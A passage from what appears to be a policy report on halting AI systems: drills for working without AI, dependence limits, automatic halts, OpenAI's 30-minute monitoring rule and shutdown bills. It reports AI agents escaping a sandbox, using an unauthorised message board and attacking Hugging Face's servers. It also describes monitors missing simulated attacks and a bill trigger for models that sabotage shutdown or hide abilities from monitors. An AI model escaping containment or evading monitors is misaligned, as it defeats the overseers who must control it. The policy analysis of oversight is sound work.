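A sensible series of drills starts on paper, with staff checking the plan for steps that depend on the AI system. Staff then disconnect the system at one site, at an agreed time, and work a shift without it. Observers record how long the switch took, what went wrong and how much work piled up. Reconnecting also needs practice, because staff have to enter the work they did without the system. Later drills can last longer, come without warning and involve several sites at once, since a site cannot borrow help from its neighbours when the whole region is disconnected.

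E-ISAC and SANS want utilities to rehearse cutting remote access and separating their control systems from other networks, and to vary the scenarios because the next attacker may behave differently. CISA suggests training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or what they see and hear.

#### What drills cost

Drills take staff time, reduce output, and carry some risk of an accident. Neither the E-ISAC report nor the agencies' guidance gives a figure for these costs, but the table at the start of this section allows a rough estimate of how much a fallback is worth. If an emergency with a 50 percent chance of real danger comes once in twenty years, the fallback saves 300 each time, so it is worth up to 15 a year, including drills. If the typical emergency has only a 20 percent chance of being real, the fallback is worth up to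 6 a year.

In medicine, a drill may harm patients, because a doctor working without the software that marks growths may miss some that it would have caught. A clinic could reduce this risk by running the software out of the doctor's view and showing the doctor its marks before the patient leaves. The doctor would get practice, though perhaps less than in a real halt, because they would know that the software will catch what they miss.

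#### Banks as an example

The banking sector already runs realistic exercises. In 2024 the European Central Bank tested how 109 banks would cope with a successful cyberattack, and 28 of them went through a deeper test with an actual recovery exercise and an on-site inspection. Insurance Journal's *ECB's Cyber Security Test Shows 'Room for Improvement' for Banks* (2024) reports that supervisors told banks to work on keeping their business going after an attack, their backups and their oversight of outside suppliers. Supervisors in Britain and Denmark have held similar exercises.

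DORA has since required certain banks to run one kind of drill, a threat-led penetration test, every three years. Specialists imitate real attackers and try to break into the bank's systems. An official quoted in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) said around 80 banking groups had already received notice.

Neither exercise quite tests what would happen after a halt. The penetration test shows whether intruders can get in and whether the bank notices them. The recovery exercise shows how quickly the bank can restore its own systems, but after a halt the bank would have to work without one of them. A bank could do well in both and still be unable to process loans without its AI model. However, the exercises show that a supervisor can make competing firms take part in demanding drills, and the supervisor could add a day without AI to the programme.

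In a survey by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79 percent of 459 security and compliance professionals had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data-security software, so it benefits from a high figure, and the respondents may not be typical. Still, an organisation that has never tried stopping its AI agents is unlikely to have practised working without them.

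### Substitutes that fail together

Two AI products with different names may run in the same company's data centres or use the same underlying model. In October 2025 a failure at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, disrupted financial and consumer platforms for hours. Shortly afterwards, a faulty configuration change at Microsoft Azure caused more outages. The law firm Katten cites both as evidence that financial firms depend on too few providers.

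If a regulator halts one model, the data centre that hosts it keeps running, so a second model there can still replace it. Sharing a cloud is therefore mainly a problem in outages, or if the order closes the data centre itself.

A fallback is much less useful if it shares a base model with the system it replaces. Suppose a hospital has two diagnostic products from different vendors, both built on the same model. An order against that model removes both products at once, so the cost of the halt goes back up to 400. If the regulator halts only the first product, the hospital moves its patients to the second, which has the same fault. That halt costs only 100 but averts almost none of the harm.

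Firms often can't tell from outside whether two products rely on the same model, because vendors need not advertise whose model they use. Mondaq advises businesses to ask suppliers about the models behind their AI features, and Guccione wants organisations to list the model each important process depends on. Such a list would reveal a shared supplier, but not a fault that two rival models share because their developers trained them on similar data. To find that, the firm or the regulator would have to test both models. The safest substitutes are those that work differently, such as older rule-based programs or trained people, though they are usually worse at the job.

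### Who pays for spare capacity

A company that maintains a fallback pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. If it bears a fifth of the cost of a halt, the 300 saved in each emergency is worth 60 to the company. With one emergency every twenty years, it would spend at most 3 a year on the fallback, although spending up to 15 would benefit the public. Until an emergency happens, a competitor that spends nothing on a fallback can charge less.

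Some insurance policies cover business interruptions even without a cyberattack, according to Mondaq. A payout can keep a company solvent after a halt, but it does not restore service to customers or patients.

A rule that applies to every competitor removes much of the disadvantage of paying for fallbacks, which is an argument for binding duties like DORA's over voluntary ones. But DORA does not apply to firms outside the EU, so a bank in Frankfurt may still have to pay for fallbacks when its rival in New York does not.

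Companies also have their own reasons to keep some fallbacks. AI services go down far more often than governments halt them, and a customer who can switch suppliers can bargain better when prices rise. These are good reasons to connect a second model but weaker reasons to keep staff practiced at working without AI, because a company can usually wait out a three-hour outage. Left to themselves, firms will probably prepare enough for short interruptions but too little for a halt that lasts months.

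### Work that people cannot take over

Some tasks have no human fallback. People could not check a large bank's card payments for fraud as fast as customers make them, however many staff the bank hired. Older software can do some of this work, since banks used fixed rules to spot fraud before they used machine learning. The hardest cases are services that only became possible with AI, because there is no earlier method to go back to.

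For those, the remaining option is to limit dependence before it forms. Mondaq's first piece of advice to businesses is to use AI only where a shutdown could not have serious consequences. CISA recommends that operators first consider whether an established technology meets their needs, and that they limit AI's active control of equipment without a human involved. It adds that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for more delegation, arguing that handing work to machines need not mean a permanent loss of control as long as people keep replacement options and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

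In the second invented example from the section on when a decision-maker would halt, the halting cost rises with the square of dependence. If a regulator wants to be able to act when the danger is 25 percent likely, a limit would have to keep dependence below about 38. At that level the halting cost is 72, about a quarter of the 290 in harm at stake.

Regulators cannot measure dependence on AI directly, but they could adapt a rule that grid operators already use. Grid operators keep enough generation in reserve to survive the sudden loss of a large power station. Similarly, a regulator could let an AI system take on only as much work as other equipment and staff could pick up if the system stopped. Drills would show how much that is. The limit would rise as an operator built up its fallbacks, so a utility that wanted to use more AI would have a reason to train more people.

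Such limits have drawbacks even if no emergency ever comes. If an AI system finds cancers that doctors miss, holding back its use until there are enough doctors to replace it would delay some patients' diagnoses. An army would be unlikely to accept a limit that its enemy ignored. Companies would also press for exemptions, and their case would be strongest for the most useful systems, which are likely to become the hardest to halt.

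A limit on how an AI system is used is still easier to enforce than a threat to halt it. A government can refuse people permission to build by a river even if it can't credibly refuse to help them after a flood. Similarly, a regulator who turns down a hospital's request to let an AI system clear scans by itself disappoints the hospital and the supplier. If the regulator approves the request, halting the system five years later would leave patients without a diagnosis.

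## Automatic halts and shutdown laws

People who expect to hesitate in an emergency can decide beforehand when a system should stop. Under a *default halt*, the system stops unless someone decides in time to keep it running. Many trains, for example, have a handle or pedal that the driver must keep pressed. If the driver collapses, the brakes come on without anyone having to decide to stop the train.

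If a minister with an ordinary shutdown power can't decide whether to use it, the AI system keeps running. Under a default halt, the system stops unless the minister signs an exemption. If an exempted system later causes a disaster, everyone can see who signed, so officials who worry about blame have less reason to keep a suspect system running.

A default halt only partly solves the problem of time inconsistency, because whoever can write the rule can usually suspend it. A minister who is sure that stopping a hospital's AI system would do more harm than good will sign an exemption. The rule works best when officials are unsure, or when they privately think a halt is right but don't want to order it themselves.

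### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a procedure close to a default halt for its own research. Software monitors a model's internal activity, actions and chain of thought (the running notes in which it reasons about a task). If the software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring covers reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, it covers all work with tools.

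Staff had no such rule before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what this meant, and the tests resumed. Six days later, the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The new rule would require responders who didn't understand such an alert to stop the run.

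OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This may overstate how good the monitoring is, because the company used lessons from the incident to get better at detecting that kind of behaviour.

The procedure still needs a person to act, so the run would carry on if all three teams ignored the page. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that a model in training got onto the internet on 20 September. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but the run did not stop automatically as expected, and more than two hours passed before somebody stopped it by hand. The model had sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one about the capital of France, so the delay seems to have done little harm, but it lasted more than four times as long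 as the rule allows.

OpenAI's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would not depend on a person who might hesitate, but they are software and can fail. The reviewer in September may even have been slower to act because the run was supposed to stop by itself.

A default halt also does nothing if monitoring fails to detect the problem. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. It missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's chain of thought, and Fortune cites research showing that this does not always accurately reflect what the model is trying to do.

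### How many false alarms a default halt can afford

When danger is rare, most alarms are false. The hypothetical test from the section on when a decision-maker would halt flags 90 percent of dangerous systems and 5 percent of harmless ones. If it checks 10,000 training runs, of which 100 are dangerous, it flags 90 dangerous runs and 495 harmless ones. The number of needless halts depends on how many of those 495 the staff can clear before time runs out.

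| False alarms cleared in time | Needless halts | Justified halts | Share of halts justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 495 | 90 | 15% |
| 80% | 99 | 90 | 48% |
| 95% | 25 | 90 | 78% |

These figures assume that staff never clear a dangerous run by mistake. Giving them two hours instead of 30 minutes would let them clear more false alarms, but the dangerous runs would also continue for two hours.

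Under the opposite rule, staff would stop a run only if they could prove within 30 minutes that it was dangerous. If they managed this for 30 of the 90 dangerous runs, they would order no needless halts but would leave 60 dangerous runs going. The default halt would stop those 60 as well, but if staff can clear 80 percent of false alarms, it would also stop 99 harmless runs. It therefore takes 159 extra halts to prevent 60 extra harms, so the default halt is the better rule if a halt does less than about 38 percent as much harm as a dangerous run left going.

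Pausing a training run that can resume later probably does far less damage than that, but halting a system that other people depend on may not. In the second invented example, the damage from halting rises with the square of dependence and passes 38 percent of the harm at a dependence of about 52. Above that level, halting by default would do more damage than waiting for proof.

Default halts therefore suit systems that few people depend on, and are a poor fit for the systems in step 5 of the argument. But a regulator could adopt the rule while dependence is still low. Hospitals that expect occasional automatic halts have a reason to keep staff practiced at working without the system, and to avoid relying on it for anything that cannot be interrupted.

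### Why stock markets accept automatic halts

US stock exchanges have the best-known default halt. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 percent. These two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day.

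Regulators introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Before the pandemic, they had halted trading on only one day, in October 1997. In March 2020, the rule that stops trading when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent took effect four times in eight trading days, on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. On 16 March, prices fell so far at the opening that trading stopped almost at once, and the index still finished the day about 12 percent down.

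The halts did not stop prices falling, and economists disagree about how much such pauses help, but the exchanges kept the rule. One reason is that everybody knew when each halt would end. *T* in the formula for the halting cost was always 15 minutes, so a trader who could not sell at 9:35 knew that she could at 9:50. The four halts together lasted an hour. Exchanges had also published the trigger years before, so firms had written software that expected it. Everyone stopped at once, so no firm could get ahead of its rivals during a halt. And no official had to defend a decision to halt, because a 7 percent fall in the index triggered it automatically.

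Exchanges also pause individual shares for a few minutes after sharp price moves, which happens often enough that traders treat it as routine. A firm whose software cannot cope with a pause therefore finds out on an ordinary day, when the mistake costs little. If a hospital's AI system stopped for 15 minutes on a few unannounced days each year, the hospital would also learn whether its fallback worked.

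A trading halt may give traders time to calm down and become better informed, but a pause does not make an AI model safer. After 15 minutes the model is unchanged, and someone must either find the fault or decide to restart without finding it. The automatic halt removes hesitation over stopping the system, but people then face the same hesitation over restarting it. A rule that kept the system off until someone showed it was safe would remove that hesitation too, but nobody would know how long the halt would last, so users could no longer plan to wait it out.

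AI systems have no agreed measure, like the S&P 500, that could trigger an automatic halt. A monitoring program's judgment that an agent is probably misbehaving is easy to dispute, and people have more reason to dispute it if the system earns a lot of money.

### Deliberate triggering and pressure to loosen the rule

Anyone who knows what triggers an automatic halt can try to cause one. If an army's planning system shuts itself down when it detects tampering, an enemy who cannot take control of it could still disable it by tampering just enough to trigger the shutdown. A competitor could try to halt a company's customer-service agent by sending it messages that look like an attack. Keeping the trigger secret makes this harder, but it also stops users from preparing for halts.

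People may also change their behaviour because they expect a halt. On 4 January 2016, China's stock markets began using a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market after a 7 percent fall. It closed the market that day and again on 7 January, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule that night, after four trading days. Investors who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell before the halt, so the rule may have sped up the falls it was meant to slow.

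The Chinese rule shows how quickly officials can abandon a default halt that proves expensive. But pressure can also lead them to make a halt easier to trigger. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell about 9 percent in an afternoon and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The first market-wide halt required a 10 percent fall, so trading never stopped. Regulators later lowered the threshold to 7 percent.

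Pressure to loosen an AI trigger will probably be stronger than pressure to tighten it, because people notice when a system stops for no good reason. If a trigger is set too high and a dangerous system keeps working well, there may be no sign of a problem until much later. A regulator could guard against this by forbidding changes to the trigger for a month after a halt, and by giving the decision to someone who lost no money in the halt. OpenAI's rule has neither protection, since the company both writes the rule and bears the cost of each pause.

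### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lawmakers have mostly proposed shutdown powers that someone must choose to use. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would give the power to the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example through an online service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems that a company offers only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The secretary would revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year.

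An electricity company that built its own AI system to run its network and never sold the system would fall outside these definitions, as would a military system that only the army uses. The secretary could reach a power grid only if it relied on a commercial model, and then only through the model's supplier.

#### What would trigger an order

The secretary may issue an order after determining that one of four kinds of incident has occurred outside structured testing:

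- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, for example by gaining unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the model).

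Three of these require no damage, so the secretary could act before anyone died. But the incident must already have happened, so a test showing that a model could help build a weapon would not be enough.

The bill might not have covered the cases that prompted it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. Anadolu describes the attack as a warning rather than an event that would necessarily have activated the law. The bill probably doesn't cover the jailbreak of Fable 5 either, because the researchers got the model to do what they wanted, and none of the four triggers clearly covers misuse by a person.

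#### Graduated orders and the cost of a halt

Companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the model down. Any emergency order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, so it could start with one group of accounts and escalate to a full shutdown.

Proportion here means proportion to the danger. The clause on emergency orders does not mention what a halt would do to users. A separate list of what the secretary must consider when writing the rules includes the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It also includes milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version.

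The backup provision does not yet bind anyone. It would do so only if the secretary put it into the rules, so Anadolu reports that developers "could" have to move dependent services. Even then, the rules would apply to the developer. OpenAI or Anthropic could keep last year's model ready but could not supply a hospital with radiologists, and the bill would not require the hospital to prepare for a halt.

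#### After the order

A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and warn users where possible. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill does not give these rights to customers who lose the service.

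The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a halt would become the default only once the secretary had signed one, and would then continue until somebody acted to end it. This protects against an official who later loses their nerve. But it may make the first decision harder, because the secretary would be imposing a loss with no end date. An order that lapsed after seven days unless renewed would be easier to sign, but a suspect system would come back on if the secretary hesitated to renew the order.

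A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine is roughly 15 times what the smallest covered company earns from its system, about $1.4 million a day. A company earning $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep its system running. The attorney general could also take it to court, which would probably deter it more than the fine.

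Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. He will be in a stronger position then, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post and their party won control of both chambers in November. But Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that President Trump has promised to veto Democratic legislation, though AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties.

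### Other shutdown laws and bills

The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the government act before an incident. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill also includes audits by independent organisations and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

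The AI Kill Switch Act would require officials to show that something had gone wrong, while the FRONTIER Act would require them to predict that something was about to. Acting on a prediction could prevent far more harm, but a prediction would be much easier to dispute, and a company facing a shutdown would dispute it.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers. In November, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that offer more protection, but had not published a new text by the end of the month. Neither bill had become law by then.

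#### California

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able to shut them down fully. Developers would also have had to take into account the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill left developers to weigh that risk themselves, and because they would lose revenue from a shutdown, they would have had a reason to judge the risk to be high.

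Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses, not that a shutdown would do too much damage. The transparency law he signed a year later left out the shutdown requirement.

On 18 November 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom's office published recommendations for mandatory AI safety standards. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that they include baseline standards set by the state, and that the Californian and federal proposals would allow emergency shutdowns without clearly defining what would trigger them. California had not enacted the recommendations. The article argues that a legislature can authorise a shutdown in one sentence, and that the harder questions are what evidence triggers it, who may act and whether anyone has tested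 the procedure.

#### Montana, the European Union and Britain

Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, mainly limits the government's power to restrict people's use of computers, but it also covers AI systems that control critical infrastructure. Anyone who deploys such a system must adopt a risk management policy that considers a recognised standard. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, this puts a duty on the users of AI systems, which could reduce the disruption a shutdown would cause. But a utility might have a good policy and no staff who could carry it out.

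Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives the stop function to the people who use a system. Those who oversee a high-risk system, such as one that helps to run a power network, must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". This wording covers accidents caused by a sudden stop, which are the one-off losses in the halting cost formula, but not the work that goes undone while the system is off. A scanner that stops without injuring the patient would meet the requirement even if the hospital had nobody to read the scans.

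The overseer who can shut down an AI system usually works for the organisation that needs it. The three halts of 2026 suggest that such a person will be slower to act than an outside regulator. The AI Act is law, but the EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

An amendment proposed in the British Parliament would create a last-resort power over AI workloads, the computing jobs that AI systems run in data centres. A power aimed at data centres would still work if the developer refused to cooperate or was abroad. But data centre operators may not know what each job is for, so officials would find it harder to exempt a hospital's systems.

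### Objections to a required switch

Critics of mandatory shutdown mechanisms warn that a hacker who gained control of one could turn off a model that thousands of businesses rely on. MuleSoft already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, Axios reports, lets an operator stop a single request, a single agent or a whole company's account. Someone who stole that operator's login could do the same to a business whose agents were working properly.

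The design of the AI Kill Switch Act partly answers this objection. As Anadolu explains, the company would carry out a shutdown order itself, and the bill would not give the government a shutdown button or access to companies' servers. An attacker who broke into the Department of Homeland Security could at most forge an order, which the company could check with a phone call.

The large AI companies can already switch off their models, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 on the day the order arrived. The bill would therefore create few new targets. It might make the existing ones more attractive, though, because CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting models down, which attackers could read. A company threatened with fines of $20 million a day might also check a forged order less carefully.

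The other objection is that businesses have built AI into so much of their work that using the kill switch would be disruptive. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reported this worry within days of the bill's introduction. The sponsors mainly reply that most orders would be limited. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes a graduated framework, from slowing a system down to shutting it off, that matches the government's tools to the severity of the incident.

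This is a good reply when the danger is limited to one capability or one group of users. It is weaker when every copy of a model has the same fault, because for that case the bill provides only for a possible rule on backups.

Supporters also deny that control and progress conflict. In the announcement from Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." That is true, but drivers brake every few minutes and lose only a second or two each time. A power reserved for catastrophes would be more like a train's emergency cord, which few passengers have ever pulled. Beall's comparison is a better argument for small, frequent halts than for the bill as written.

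Other backers make a narrower claim. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, complained in a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that the law does not yet require leading developers to be able to turn off a model that malfunctions or escapes control. The bill would close that gap and give more people effective tools to order a halt, but it would not make them more willing to accept the consequences of using them.

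Public opinion could affect that readiness. In November a series of outages disrupted email, air travel and banking in the United States. The director of national intelligence said officials had found no link between them, Giella reports, but the outages increased concern about how vulnerable AI could make important institutions. Such outages could lead some people to want a faster way to stop failing systems and others to want officials never to stop one on purpose.

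None of the bills would require companies to switch off a widely used model for an hour to see what breaks. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for audits, but only to check that a company has obeyed an order. The secretary could add such drills to the rules, and a company could probably start by running them at night.

### Building the capacity before anyone needs it

Some researchers want governments to build the ability to halt AI before deciding whether to use it. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), they call for an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development and use around the world.

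They would like governments to use this capacity to halt the most advanced AI work. But a government that disagrees about the danger could still want the capacity, because building it doesn't commit anyone to a halt. This partly resolves Collingridge's dilemma, in which control is easy only before people know they need it. Governments can prepare while it is still easy, then wait for evidence before deciding whether to order a halt.

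Preparation would include locating advanced computer chips, being able to inspect how people use them, and agreeing on who may order a halt, which takes years. A government that started after an alarming incident would have the same problem as the Pentagon, which spent months on work it could have done before its dispute with Anthropic.

One version would build a default halt into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that run only with a valid licence and stop if nobody renews it. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist, but that engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that the countries with access to such chips would need to coordinate.

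Licensed chips would remove hesitation almost completely, since officials could halt a system by not renewing its licence. But if hackers, a strike or a software fault stopped the licensing office from issuing renewals, every AI system on those chips would stop together, even if none was dangerous. Hospitals could not switch to another company's model, because it would need a licence too. A long grace period would reduce this risk but would also let a dangerous system run until its licence expired.

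An off switch built early would speed up a halt once it was ordered and make it harder for a developer to refuse. It would not reduce the harm to people who already depend on AI. Barnett and Scher's proposal is therefore more promising for halting the development of new models, which people do not yet depend on, than for shutting down systems in daily use.
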